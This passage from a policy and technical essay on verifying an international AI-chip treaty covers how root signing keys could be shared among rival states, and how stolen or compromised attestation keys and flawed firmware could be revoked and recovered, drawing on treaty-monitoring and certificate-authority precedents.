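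The threat of losing sales is also weaker for a company that sells mainly at home. Huawei has few American sales to lose, and Beijing could protect Huawei's domestic market after a scandal, so this threat gives Washington little reason to believe a "pass" from a Chinese chip in China. NVIDIA has far more foreign customers to lose, but a Chinese agency would still have to consider what the company would do under a secret order.

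The parties can take away some of the chipmaker's powers without replacing it. They can keep their own lists of registered keys and approved hashes, and inspectors could install a second key, which would protect against copies of the factory secret made earlier. The power to certify new chips is harder to take away, because someone must vouch that each accelerator added to the register after the treaty begins is genuine, and at present only its manufacturer has the records to do so.

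## Who else could hold the root key

The manufacturer could supply its records of genuine chips without holding the root key. A treaty organisation could sign the certificates instead, each state could run its own root, or each certificate could require several holders to sign together.

Whoever signs the chips' certificates has to reassure two governments with opposite worries. The verifying state fears that the signer will certify a fake chip that reports "pass" every week, and the host state fears that the signer will certify a fake chip that reports "fail". American weapons scientists faced much the same problem in the early 1970s, when they planned instruments for a proposed ban on nuclear tests.

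### Why the verifier must not be able to forge

The United States wanted to put seismometers in boreholes in the Soviet Union and receive their readings. Sandia National Laboratories, where the mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked, had to make those readings trustworthy. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* gives two conditions. The readings could not be secret, because the Soviet government had to see that the stations sent only seismic data. The Soviet government also had to be unable to forge a reading that the Americans would accept.

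A digital signature meets both conditions. The Americans would put a private key in the borehole package and give the Soviet side the public key. If anyone tampered with the package, it would erase the private key. Sandia's first design, from 1972, came before public-key methods were openly published. It used the same secret key to create and check each authentication code, so the Americans had to finish using each key before giving it to the Soviet side.

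The signature could convince the United States that a reading was authentic, but it couldn't prove this to anyone else. The Americans knew the private key, so if they took an incriminating reading to the United Nations, the Soviet government could call it a fabrication and nobody could prove otherwise. Simmons concluded that a verifier who wants to persuade third parties must be unable to forge the evidence. A failing verdict from an AI chip in China would have the same problem if the United States could have signed it.

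Sandia considered combining three secret keys, from the host, the monitor and an arbiter, into one, but dropped the idea because of practical difficulties over whose equipment to trust. Instead, each party would supply its own signing device with its own private key, and the data would pass through all the devices in turn. A host that published its key to cast doubt on a reading would fail, because the other signatures would still hold. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, claims that an undetectable forgery would require every party to take part.

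The paper assumes that the seismometer itself gives true readings. If it gave false ones, all the devices would sign them. Several secure elements on one AI accelerator would have the same weakness if they all relied on the accelerator's own count of its work.

### The alternatives side by side

| Arrangement | Who could certify a fake chip | Who could block a real one | Who must be trusted at manufacture |
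|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | The organisation, or an intruder who controls its signing system | The organisation | The factory, and whoever tells the organisation that a key is inside a real chip |
| A root for each state, with cross-certification | Each state, for the chips it certifies | Either state, by refusing to recognise the other's root | The certifying state and its factories |
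| Two certificates on every chip | Only the two issuers together | Either issuer | The factory, since one copied key would defeat both certificates |
| A secure element from each side | Only the two suppliers together | Either supplier | For each side, the maker of its own element; for both, the maker of the accelerator |
| Split root key | Any group with enough shares | Any group that can leave the others short of shares | The factory, and whoever supplies the list of keys to certify |

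Every arrangement stops the chipmaker from certifying a fake chip on its own, but only separate secure elements offer much protection if the factory has copied a key.

### A treaty organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already collects signed data from a network planned to have 337 monitoring stations. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a security token at each station generates the key pair, and the operators send the public key to a certificate authority. If a signature fails verification, the data centre does not use the data to detect events.

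Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an international monitoring body set up such an authority from 1999. They don't name the body, but it is very probably the CTBTO. The body's sensors covered the air, the oceans and the ground, and its certificate system came from Baltimore Technologies, the maker of UniCERT. In a 2026 call for bids, *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services*, the CTBTO asks suppliers to take over certificates that UniCERT issued.

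The body's member states did not trust each other, so it considered splitting the authority's signing key among several holders. It decided against this because researchers had found ways for a few dishonest participants to forge signatures in some of the schemes then available, and because nobody had a practical scheme for the signature standard that several members preferred. The body settled for a procedural rule that several officers had to request the same certificate before the authority would issue it. This prevented a single corrupt officer from certifying a false station. But the signing key presumably stayed whole inside the authority's system, so an intruder who took over that system could have signed certificates without the officers' requests.

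Some underground detectors could not produce a standard certificate request, which contains proof that the sender has the private key. Observers therefore went to the site, read the public key from the device and sent it to the key centre in signed messages. Inspectors could register AI chips the same way, but they would need far more people, since a million accelerators is about 3,000 times the number of monitoring stations.

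The CTBTO shows that an international body can run a certificate authority for rival states over a long period. Its 2026 call for bids shows that such a body still depends on commercial suppliers. The call requires goods and services to come from states that have signed the treaty, which include the United States, China and Russia.

A false signature would also do less damage to the monitoring network than to a chip treaty. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that many stations cover overlapping areas, so if someone altered one station's data to hide an explosion, nearby stations would probably still record the tremor. A chip treaty would lack this backup because no chip measures what another chip did.

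### A root for each state

Passports already work without a common root key. Each country has its own root key, which certifies the keys that sign the data on its passport chips. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, runs a directory through which countries share certificates and revocation lists, but it has no key that could sign any country's passports. Countries can also exchange root certificates directly, and some publish a signed list of the foreign roots they accept.

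The system suits passports because every state has the right to say who its citizens are, but it does not prove the state is telling the truth. According to British police, two suspects in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning entered Britain on genuine Russian passports in false names. Checking the signatures on such passports would not have revealed that the names were false.

A host state that certified its own accelerators could also certify fake chips. Cross-certification, in which each state's root key signs a certificate for the other's root key, would not prevent this. It lets software in either country accept both certificate chains and confirms which root key belongs to the other government, but it adds no evidence about that government's chips.

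The states could instead certify each other's chips. American inspectors would register accelerators in China and sign certificates for their keys, and Chinese inspectors would do the same in the United States. China could not then make up a nonexistent chip that always passes, but the United States could make up one that fails, and China would have no certificate of its own with which to contradict it.

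### Two certificates or two secure elements

If every chip carried a certificate from each side, and the checking software required both, neither government alone could create valid credentials for a nonexistent chip. Either could delay a new chip by refusing to sign. The scheme needs no new cryptography, and the certificates could use different algorithms in case one side suspected a weakness in the other's. But both certificates could be for the same device identity key. If the factory had copied that key, reports signed with the copy would still come with two valid certificates.

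Each state could supply its own secure element, which would sign the verdict with a key that state's government had created. The verifying state would accept the verdict only if both signatures were valid. A chipmaker that had kept its factory secrets could not forge either signature. The elements would still have to resist physical attack, since the host state would have both in its building.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a stronger version for the guarantee processor, which sits between an AI chip and the outside world. Everything would pass through two processors that follow the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it believed the blocs would not collude. A second processor would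 also help with the single point of failure that Ansari warns about when there is only one.

Both blocs still have to trust whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the comparison circuit inside several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They accept that duplication would add to the cost, and consider a rise in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price tolerable. Two elements that only sign verdicts would be simpler, because the verifying state could compare the signed verdicts itself and the chip would need no comparison circuit. If the verdicts disagreed, inspectors would have to examine the chip to find out which element was at fault.

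### Splitting the key among five holders

A threshold signature needs a minimum number of key holders to take part, and no holder has the whole key. The usual method hides the key in a curve. Suppose the secret key is 5 and three holders must cooperate. The parties choose a curve that has the value 5 at *x* = 0, such as

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 2*x* + *x*².

The five holders receive its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 8, 13, 20, 29 and 40. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type. From the first three shares, anyone can calculate

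3 × 8 − 3 × 13 + 20 = 5.

Many such curves pass through any two points, so two holders cannot work out the key. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

The holders can sign without revealing their shares to each other. In one common scheme, called BLS, the holders turn the message into a point *M* on an elliptic curve, and the full signature is the key times *M*. The first three holders publish 8·*M*, 13·*M* and 20·*M*. Anyone can combine these with the same weights:

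3·(8·*M*) − 3·(13·*M*) + 20·*M* = 5·*M*.

This is the correct signature, although nobody has calculated the key. The holders also have to create the shares jointly, because if one person chose the curve, that person could keep a copy of the key.

Suppose bloc A has two shares, bloc B has two, and a neutral state has one. The result depends on how many must sign.

| Signatures required | Who could certify a fake chip | Who could block a real one |
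|---|---|---|
| 3 | Either bloc with the neutral state, or with one defector from the other bloc | Either bloc with the neutral state |
| 4 | The two blocs together; or one bloc with the neutral state and one defector | Either bloc alone |
| 5 | Only all five together | Any single holder |

If a certificate requires three signatures, bloc A needs only the neutral state's support to certify fake chips against bloc B's wishes, which bloc B could not accept. If it requires four, bloc A and the neutral state are one signature short, but bloc B can block any certificate by not signing.

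Any threshold that stops the others from signing without bloc B also gives bloc B a veto. If *k* of *n* signatures are required, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 shares. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. In the example that requires four signatures, *n* − *k* is one share, and the other four holders could still sign without it.

Four signatures is the better choice for certificates. A forged certificate could hide a violation for years, while a blocked one only delays a new chip, and the chips already in the register keep working. The delay could still be expensive. A government in a trade dispute could hold up its rival's new data centres without admitting why, so the treaty should set a deadline for giving technical reasons and specify what happens if nobody gives any.

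The neutral state matters less than it seems. Because four signatures are required, it cannot block anything alone or forge anything with only one bloc's help. Its main use is to sign when one of a bloc's two holders is unavailable. It also introduces a risk, because a bloc that wins it over needs only one defector from the other bloc to forge a signature. Each bloc should therefore keep its two shares in separate agencies.

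Instead of using threshold signatures, each holder could sign the certificate separately, and the checking software could count the valid signatures. This gives the same balance of power and also shows who signed, which a combined BLS signature does not. Threshold signing is more useful where existing hardware has room for only one root key.

### The internet's key ceremonies

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Since 2010, a root key has anchored the signatures that protect its answers, under a standard called DNSSEC. The organisation in charge, ICANN, uses the key in a ceremony about four times a year. At least three of seven volunteers from the internet community must attend to release the smartcards that activate the hardware module holding the key. The participants follow a published script, and anyone can watch online. In February 2020, the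 ceremony was delayed a few days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill it.

This model works well for letting outsiders see how a root key is used, but less well for sharing one between rival states. The smartcards control access to modules that each contain the whole key, and both sites that hold these modules are in the United States. A government that seized a module and the cards could try to use the key without the volunteers. Splitting the key into shares held on both blocs' territory would avoid this problem.

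Chip certificates would also need many more signatures. A million accelerators a year is about 2,700 a day, and officials cannot hold a signing ceremony for each. NVIDIA uses intermediate keys, rather than its root key, to sign chip certificates. If a treaty split the root key but left the intermediate keys at the factory, the factory could still certify fake chips on its own. The root key's holders would have to control the intermediate keys too, or sign one hash that covers a whole day's certificates.

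### Copied keys and the factory

Even complete control over certificates would not prevent one of the worst frauds. If the factory kept a copy of chip 48213's private key, any verdict signed with the copy would still be backed by a genuine certificate from all five holders, because they decide which public keys count as chips but cannot control who has the private keys.

Sharing the root key therefore also requires oversight of the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body with representatives of each major bloc on site at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and the body would assign chips to test sites at random so that a corrupt factory could not send its altered chips to a friendly laboratory. Inspectors would also examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, they would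 have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. These measures are better at catching altered chips than copied secrets, because a chip would look normal even if someone had copied its secret.

### DigiNotar and public logs

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One was valid for all of Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not tell the public. The Google certificate was discovered in late August because an Iranian user's Chrome browser rejected it. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that could sign certificates for Google, and DigiNotar's was not on it. By then, someone had used the certificate against users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

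Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its own online services, had to take over its operations and replace the certificates. Similarly, if a treaty depended on one authority, the verifying state would have reason after a break-in to doubt every chip at once, including those with genuine certificates. It could still place some trust in chips that had a second certificate from another issuer.

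Other browsers accepted the false certificate because any authority on their lists could vouch for any website, and Google had no way to find out what DigiNotar had signed in Google's name. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became an experimental internet standard in 2013. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof that a log has received them.

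The logs are append-only, which means that the operator can add entries but cannot remove or change one without detection. They achieve this with a tree of hashes. With four certificates, whose hashes are H₁ to H₄, the log calculates

H₁₂ = H(H₁ || H₂), H₃₄ = H(H₃ || H₄), and top hash = H(H₁₂ || H₃₄).

The log's operator signs and publishes the top hash. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies H₄ and H₁₂. The verifying state hashes the certificate, combines the result with those two values and checks that it gets the top hash. For a million certificates, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If the operator showed each government a different log, the governments would notice as soon as they compared top hashes.

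Under a treaty, the verifying state would reject any chip whose certificate was not in the log, so a dishonest issuer would have to enter its false certificates there. Anyone reading the log could then immediately spot a second certificate for chip 48213, or more certificates than the factory had made chips. The chipmaker might object to publishing its production figures, but access to the log could be limited to the treaty parties.

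The log cannot show whether a key is inside a chip, so inspectors would still have to challenge the accelerators directly. It also cannot show that a device secret has been copied, because copying adds no entry.

### Who approves the firmware

The parties also have to decide who signs firmware updates. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the guarantee processor accept an update only if *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. This would stop a chipmaker from quietly preparing a special version for its own government.

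Aarne and Petrie prefer that those parties be a small group of major states or blocs, all of which would have to approve any new rule. Under majority voting, the other members could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. A powerful state would probably demand a veto before it joined, so Aarne and Petrie start from a system in which every member has one. The drawback is that the state least worried about a risk decides whether anyone acts on it.

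The proposals become more controversial if the firmware expires. Chips would stop working unless they regularly received a new version, for example every three months, which would keep every device up to date. One state could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new versions. It would gain most if it had secretly freed its own chips from the rules.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of parties extend the life of the existing firmware. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two states could together threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie propose partial remedies but no arrangement that removes both dangers.

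A treaty that relies on verdicts can avoid much of this problem, because a chip does not have to stop working when its firmware gets old. The verifying state can instead refuse the chip's reports and demand an explanation. Aarne and Petrie also think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If one side broke the agreement, the other could respond at once without first unlocking its own hardware.

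### Sovereignty objections

Ansari counts sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through its hardware. The most serious concern is probably that a rival could switch off a country's computers. Petrie and colleagues answer that chips could always revert to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, without anyone's permission. That would keep small systems running, but a country that depended on large AI data centres would still lose most of their value. Leaving the shutdown function out of the chip is a better answer.

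A government may also fear that a foreign secure element would spy on its data centres. Petrie and colleagues propose open designs for a device that can work offline and would send out only what its owner had reviewed and permitted. The host state could therefore read every verdict before releasing it, but it would still have to rule out messages hidden in the signatures. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this danger to a 1978 American plan for letting the Soviet Union count missiles.

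Smaller states could object that a few powers would control everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving the smaller states a joint seat among the approvers. This would give them a collective veto, though they would first have to agree among themselves, and each would still have less say than a major power.

Some governments will not let an international body pass judgement on them. Crawford and Chadwick met this problem in the monitoring system, where no member state would let the organisation interpret the data on its behalf. The organisation therefore authenticated the data and left the conclusions to governments. Similarly, a body that held the root key for AI chips could certify only that a key belonged to a particular chip, and leave each government to decide whether the host state had kept the rule.

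## Revoking keys and firmware that can no longer be trusted

The root key only controls which chips enter the register, no matter how the parties share it. They also need a way to remove a chip, because a thief may copy its key or researchers may find a bug in firmware that both sides approved. Neither event would change the chip's certificates or measurements, so the verifying state has to learn of it from another source.

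| What the parties revoke | Usual reason | How companies do it today | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | Someone has extracted it | Revocation list or online status query | One |
| An intermediate certificate | Someone has stolen a factory's signing key | The same two methods | Every chip certified below it |
| A firmware version | A security bug | Security version numbers, and keys that depend on the version | Every chip that has not updated |
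| A chip model | A flaw in the silicon, or the end of support | The manufacturer stops giving the model a good status | Every chip of that model, permanently |

### Lists and status queries

A certificate revocation list is a file of withdrawn certificates' serial numbers, which the issuer signs and dates. The verifier checks the list for every certificate in the chain. With an online status query, the verifier instead sends the serial number of one certificate and receives a signed answer, such as "good" or "revoked". NVIDIA uses online queries, and Gu and colleagues observed its checking software sending several for the H100's chain.

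A revocation query to NVIDIA can return fresher information than a published list, but it reveals which chip the verifying state is checking, and NVIDIA could give two governments different answers. A list is the same file for everyone, so governments can compare hashes of their copies. The parties could also put each list in a public log like the one for certificates. A list of 100,000 serial numbers at 20 bytes each would be only 2 megabytes.

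The parties must also decide what happens when the checker receives no revocation list or reply to its status query. If the checker accepts the certificate anyway, anyone who can block the connection can keep a stolen key in use. If it rejects the certificate, whoever runs the revocation service can make every chip fail the check by switching it off. A reasonable compromise is to let the last list stay valid for a fixed number of days.

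Revoking an intermediate certificate usually excludes more chips than necessary. A thief with a factory's signing key can certify fake chips, but does not learn the private keys of the real chips the factory certified earlier. If inspectors challenged those chips in person when they registered them, the parties can keep trusting them and reject only the certificates that nobody has checked this way.

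### Security version numbers and recovery

Firmware needs a different method, because the chip is still genuine and usually only needs an update. The chipmaker gives each release a security version number and may raise the number when the release fixes a security problem. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's customer forum, explains that an Intel processor will not load an update to its microcode (its lowest-level software) if the update's number is lower than the current one.

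This stops the host state from going back to an old release after an update, but it does nothing if the host state never installs the update. The report therefore has to include the firmware's version number, so the verifying state can reject reports from outdated firmware.

Intel calls its full procedure trusted computing base recovery. It works roughly like this:

1. Intel discloses a flaw and releases an update for the affected component.
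2. The operator installs the update. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, some processor models can load it while running, and others need new start-up firmware and a full restart.
3. The processor's certification key changes, because the key is unique to both the processor and its patched version, as Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* explains.
4. Intel issues a certificate for the new key and publishes signed data on which versions are up to date.
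5. The verifier compares the processor's report with that data.

Intel started five such recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026. If accelerators needed updates as often, the two sides would have to review new firmware about every six months.

Intel's registration service stores the root keys of a server with several processors so that it can certify new keys for that server. The owner can ask Intel to discard the root keys as soon as it has derived the certification key, but can then no longer use the service for that server. Treaty parties might prefer to have the root keys discarded, since inspectors could re-register the server themselves.

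AMD's versioned chip keys, which also let firmware compute the keys for earlier versions, serve the same purpose. A chain of hashes is a simple way to build such keys. If *K*<sub>7</sub> is the key for version 7, the key for version 6 is

*K*<sub>6</sub> = H(*K*<sub>7</sub>).

An attacker who uses a bug in version 6 to steal *K*<sub>6</sub> can calculate *K*<sub>5</sub> and *K*<sub>4</sub>, but cannot reverse the hash to get *K*<sub>7</sub>. The operator installs version 7, and the verifying state rejects anything signed with *K*<sub>6</sub> or an earlier key.

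On NVIDIA's H100, an update to the measured firmware should replace a stolen attestation key, but it cannot replace the device identity key stored in the chip's fuses. If someone steals the identity key, the only choices are to revoke the chip or give it another identity.

### Leaked keys on Android phones

Google runs one of the largest revocation systems for attestation. Banks and other services use attestation to check that an Android phone is genuine and its software is unmodified. For years, manufacturers installed the signing keys in the factory, and some failed to protect them. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how manufacturers' test tools could import unencrypted keys. If a manufacturer used the same method on phones it sold, people could copy the keys and use them to pass off a modified phone as an unmodified one.

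*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) describes how Google replaced ordinary revocation lists, which it found too inflexible, with a single online file that lists only keys with a problem. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can give a reason such as a stolen key or a software flaw. A treaty would need the same distinction, because an accusation often comes before proof.

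Many Android phones share each factory key so that the key cannot identify one person's phone. Android's rules treat 100,000 phones as a large enough group. When Google revokes a shared key, every phone in the group fails attestation, including those of honest owners. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that these owners would lose access to services that depend on attestation.

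According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it, but usually waits longer if the affected phones can securely receive new keys. It also considers how many phones the revocation would affect, so a leaked key used by many phones may stay trusted longer than one used by few. Treaty chips can avoid some of this problem, because the verifying state wants to identify each chip and can insist that each has its own key.

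Google's newer system records each phone's public key at the factory and issues the phone short-lived certificates online. It can revoke a single phone, and phones that launch with Android 16 support only this system.

The Android case is less encouraging about discovering leaked keys. Google finds them through analysis of attestation data, posts on social media and other public sites, and reports from researchers. These methods work because people trade the keys and use them on many phones. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys often last only days or a couple of weeks. A host state that used a stolen key once a week on its own servers would not advertise it, and could keep it secret for much longer.

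### How long a stolen key stays useful

A stolen key works until the verifying state stops accepting it. The exposure window is

time to discover the theft + time to agree on revocation + time to publish and deliver the list + life of cached results.

Suppose the verifying state's agency keeps its checking computer off the internet, and an official brings it a new list every Monday. If the parties decide to revoke a key just after one list goes out, the decision waits seven days for the next. The computer also saves the result of each certificate check for seven days. The other figures here are guesses:

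| Stage | Weekly list | Daily list | Daily list and a fast decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover the theft | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Agree to revoke | 14 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Publish and deliver | 7 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Let cached results expire | 7 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 88 days | 76 days | 64 days |

In the weekly case, the host state could get 12 or 13 false verdicts accepted for each stolen key. In that time, one chip doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach less than 1 per cent of the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but about 130 chips together could reach it. With a daily list and a fast decision, the host state would need about 180 chips. Discovering the theft would still take up most of the window, so random inspections that find a theft in 30 days would help more than faster delivery.

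Cached results can last longer than a week. *Store certificate revocation status locally*, Android code by Chan, lets a phone without an internet connection rely on earlier checks for 30 days. It also skips the check for certificates less than 32 days old. This is convenient for phone users, but a treaty checker should never treat a new certificate as evidence that the key is still safe. Clearing the cache whenever a new list arrives would be better, and would reduce the weekly total to 81 days.

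Real figures for how long it takes to discover misused keys are hard to find. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that the company sees misused Android keys two months earlier on average, but Licel sells this information and gives no evidence for the figure.

### Who may revoke

A chipmaker could use revocation to harm a rival state. For example, an American chipmaker could revoke the intermediate certificate that 200,000 accelerators in China depend on, citing a theft that it refuses to describe. If the treaty requires unverifiable chips to be switched off, China would lose the use of them all. A chipmaker could also do harm by refusing to revoke a key. If the host state was using a stolen key to forge "pass" verdicts, a chipmaker under its control would have good reason to leave that key off its revocation list.

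| Who decides | Main danger | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| One party | It disables a rival's chips on a pretext | Short suspensions of a few chips |
| The parties together | A party that exploits a stolen key blocks its revocation | Intermediate certificates and whole chip models |
| An automatic rule | A mistake in the rule, or someone who triggers it on purpose | Cases with proof that anyone can check |

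A treaty cannot make a government believe a verdict, so each verifying state will keep its own list of keys it distrusts. The treaty can specify the consequences of that distrust, such as an inspection or an order to switch the chip off. Serious consequences should require wider agreement.

The previous section favoured requiring four of five signatures for a new certificate, which lets either bloc veto one. If revocation also needed four signatures, either bloc could keep its own stolen keys valid. If each chip instead needed a new short-lived certificate every month, say, a bloc could disable its rival's chips by not signing. The parties therefore have to decide which side should benefit from a deadlock before they choose between revocation lists and short-lived certificates.

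One option is to let any party suspend up to, say, 1 per cent of a rival's registered chips for 30 days without giving its reasons. The suspension would trigger an inspection, and the parties could extend it only jointly. A false accusation would do the host state little harm, and inspectors would see the suspected chips quickly. After a theft of factory secrets, a party would need to suspend more than 1 per cent of the chips, and it would have to present evidence to do so.

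Automatic revocation avoids arguments, but it depends on the software being right. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that, because of an error in Intel's attestation data in May 2025, some processors needed new start-up firmware to get the best status when a simpler microcode update should have been enough. Intel called this an "implementation oversight". Under a treaty, the same mistake could make compliant chips appear outdated, so the host state should be able to challenge a result before it has to switch anything off.

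### What counts as evidence

The best evidence that a key can no longer be trusted is cryptographic. If two different verdicts are signed with the same chip's key and carry the same counter value, the chip has to come out of service, whether the key was copied or the counter was reset. Someone who finds a stolen key can prove it without publishing the key, by using it to sign a statement that the approved firmware would never sign.

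A chipmaker that kept copies of its device secrets could sign such statements for every chip in a rival country, and an automatic rule would then revoke them all. Revocation would be correct, since the keys are compromised, but it would penalize the host state for copies the chipmaker kept. The treaty could make the chipmaker's government pay for new keys, and could let the chips run under inspection until the new keys are installed.

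Claims about a method of attack are harder to judge. heise online reports that Mark Ermolov, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, said on X that he had extracted the Root Provisioning Key from an Intel processor after several years of work. Intel disputed the claim. The United States had sanctioned his employer in 2021, so American officials might have distrusted him even if he was right.

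A test in front of both sides would settle most such disputes. Inspectors could choose a chip at random and give it to the researcher to work on. The inspectors would then lock the chip in a box without power and ask the researcher for a signature on a new nonce. A valid signature would show that the researcher had extracted the key. A failed test would prove less, because the extraction method may work only some of the time.

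Intelligence agencies will often refuse to show how they learned of a theft. Suspension suits these cases because the accusing government can get an inspection without revealing its source.

### Grace periods and re-enrolment

Operators need time to install an update, and commercial grace periods are long. Intel offers its new requirements on the day of disclosure to customers who ask for them, but its default requirements lag by 12 months. For the recovery of 12 August 2025, the default requirements did not change until 12 August 2026. Intel explains that operators can also create their own grace period by downloading the old data the day before the new data appears and using it until it expires.

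A host state would learn of the flaw from the same announcement as everyone else, and could exploit it until the grace period ended. The verifying state should therefore download the data itself and set its own deadline. Intel supports this by letting a verifier check a machine's status, patch date and known flaws separately.

The deadline must still leave time for a joint review of the new firmware, or the chipmaker could use an emergency update to introduce unreviewed code. The parties could shorten the review by comparing the new source code with the approved version and rebuilding the firmware from the new code. In the meantime, inspectors would have to watch the chips, or the host state would have to switch them off.

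If a chip's identity key is revoked, inspectors have to re-enrol the chip by giving it a new key and registering it again. The new key could come from Caliptra's extra fuses, if the inspectors fill only half of them at first registration and save the rest for an emergency. Intel's processors have a factory reset that creates a new platform identity, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Endorsements of the old identity then stop working, though someone who extracted the key physically could repeat the attack.

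Recovering trust after a key leaks still raises awkward practical questions. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key?*, Elod asked Intel which recovery steps it supports, how long they take and whether they can be combined with a physical audit and seals. The parties to a treaty should have written answers to all of these questions before it comes into force.

Re-enrolment speed matters most after a large theft. If inspectors can re-enrol 200 chips a day, a data centre with 10,000 takes 50 days, and the average chip waits about 25. If the chips ran at full speed while they waited, they would together perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twenty times the strict limit. Most of them would have to stay off, under seal, until they were re-enrolled. The host state would want the inspectors to start with its most important machines, but the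 inspectors should choose at least part of the order at random so that nobody can prepare particular chips for their visit.

### What happens to earlier verdicts

Revoking a key stops the verifying state from accepting new verdicts signed with it, but the state may already have accepted a year's worth. *Aegon* (2026), a system for recording which web pages AI agents read, has phones sign a receipt for each access. Receipts that a verifier has already checked remain valid after Google revokes the phone's key. This is sensible for a publisher, who loses little from a few false receipts, but a false "pass" verdict could hide a finished training run.

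Rejecting every old verdict would be just as bad, because the verifying state would have no record for the period before the theft, and a host state could deliberately leak its own key to cancel an old "fail".

Dated commitments can preserve trust in some of the verdicts signed before a key was stolen. When a verdict arrives, the parties put its hash in a log that allows no deletions, with a date that both sides accept. Someone who steals the key in June can sign a new message and date it March, but they cannot add its hash to the log's March entries. Any verdict whose hash was logged in March must therefore have existed before the theft.

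| What went wrong | Verdicts that the dated log can save |
|---|---|
| Someone extracted the key on a known date | Those in the log before that date |
| Someone extracted the key on an unknown date | Those in the log before the earliest possible date |
| The factory kept a copy of the secret | None, unless a second key also signed them |
| The firmware had a bug | Those from firmware versions without the bug |
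| Someone broke the signature algorithm | Those in the log before anyone could break it |

The earliest date the key could have been extracted may be the day the host state received the chip. An inspection can move that date later only if the inspectors could have detected the extraction, and they can't detect every attack.

A verdict that cannot be validated from the log may still be true, so the verifying state should mark it "unconfirmed" and look for other evidence about the weeks it covers. The rule must also cover "fail" verdicts. If the host state reports a key theft only after a "fail", the log will record that order, and the host state should have to show that someone else had the key before the chip signed the verdict.

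### Flaws that no update can fix

The first program a chip runs is stored in read-only memory, so neither attackers nor the manufacturer can change it after the chip is made. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Someone with physical access could send an oversized message over the USB port and run their own code before the chip checked any signatures. Nintendo could correct the problem only in newly made consoles.

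The same kind of mistake in a treaty chip could expose the unique device secret, because the first program runs while that secret is still available. Raising the security version number would not help, because an attacker with the secret could also calculate the keys for future firmware. Extra fuse data might not help either, since the flawed program could probably read that too.

Some hardware flaws are outside the start-up code. The essay on permissionless TEEs reports that Intel's memory encryption has a weakness to physical attack that microcode cannot fix, and that both Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. Researchers forged a report that still received Intel's best status, "UpToDate", which means that the operator has installed the available updates. A flaw that Intel has no update for doesn't lower this status, so the verifying state has to keep its own list of such flaws.

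Chips also reach the end of support. After one date, Intel may offer further updates only for a fee. After a later date, Intel says, it stops looking for vulnerabilities in the product, and from the next recovery onwards the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result. The policy is reasonable, because Intel is no longer checking the processor for flaws. But if a treaty adopted it for accelerators, countries would have to replace their hardware on the chipmaker's schedule.

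The parties could pay for longer support or hire their own researchers to look for flaws. If a chip has a flaw that attackers can exploit only with physical access, the parties could keep using it in a sealed room with frequent inspections. If attackers can exploit the flaw remotely through software, retiring the chip is safer, unless engineers can add a separate secure element that does not depend on the broken part.

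### Replacing the signature algorithm

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from its public key. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but a treaty may last for decades, and the first state to build one might not announce it. That state could then forge a verdict from any chip using only the register of public keys.

The American standards agency NIST published ML-DSA in 2024 as a replacement for elliptic-curve signatures, which it has proposed to stop approving after 2035. The strongest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 4,627 bytes instead of 96. Weekly verdicts from 10,000 chips would grow from about 3.5 megabytes to about 49, which is still easy to send.

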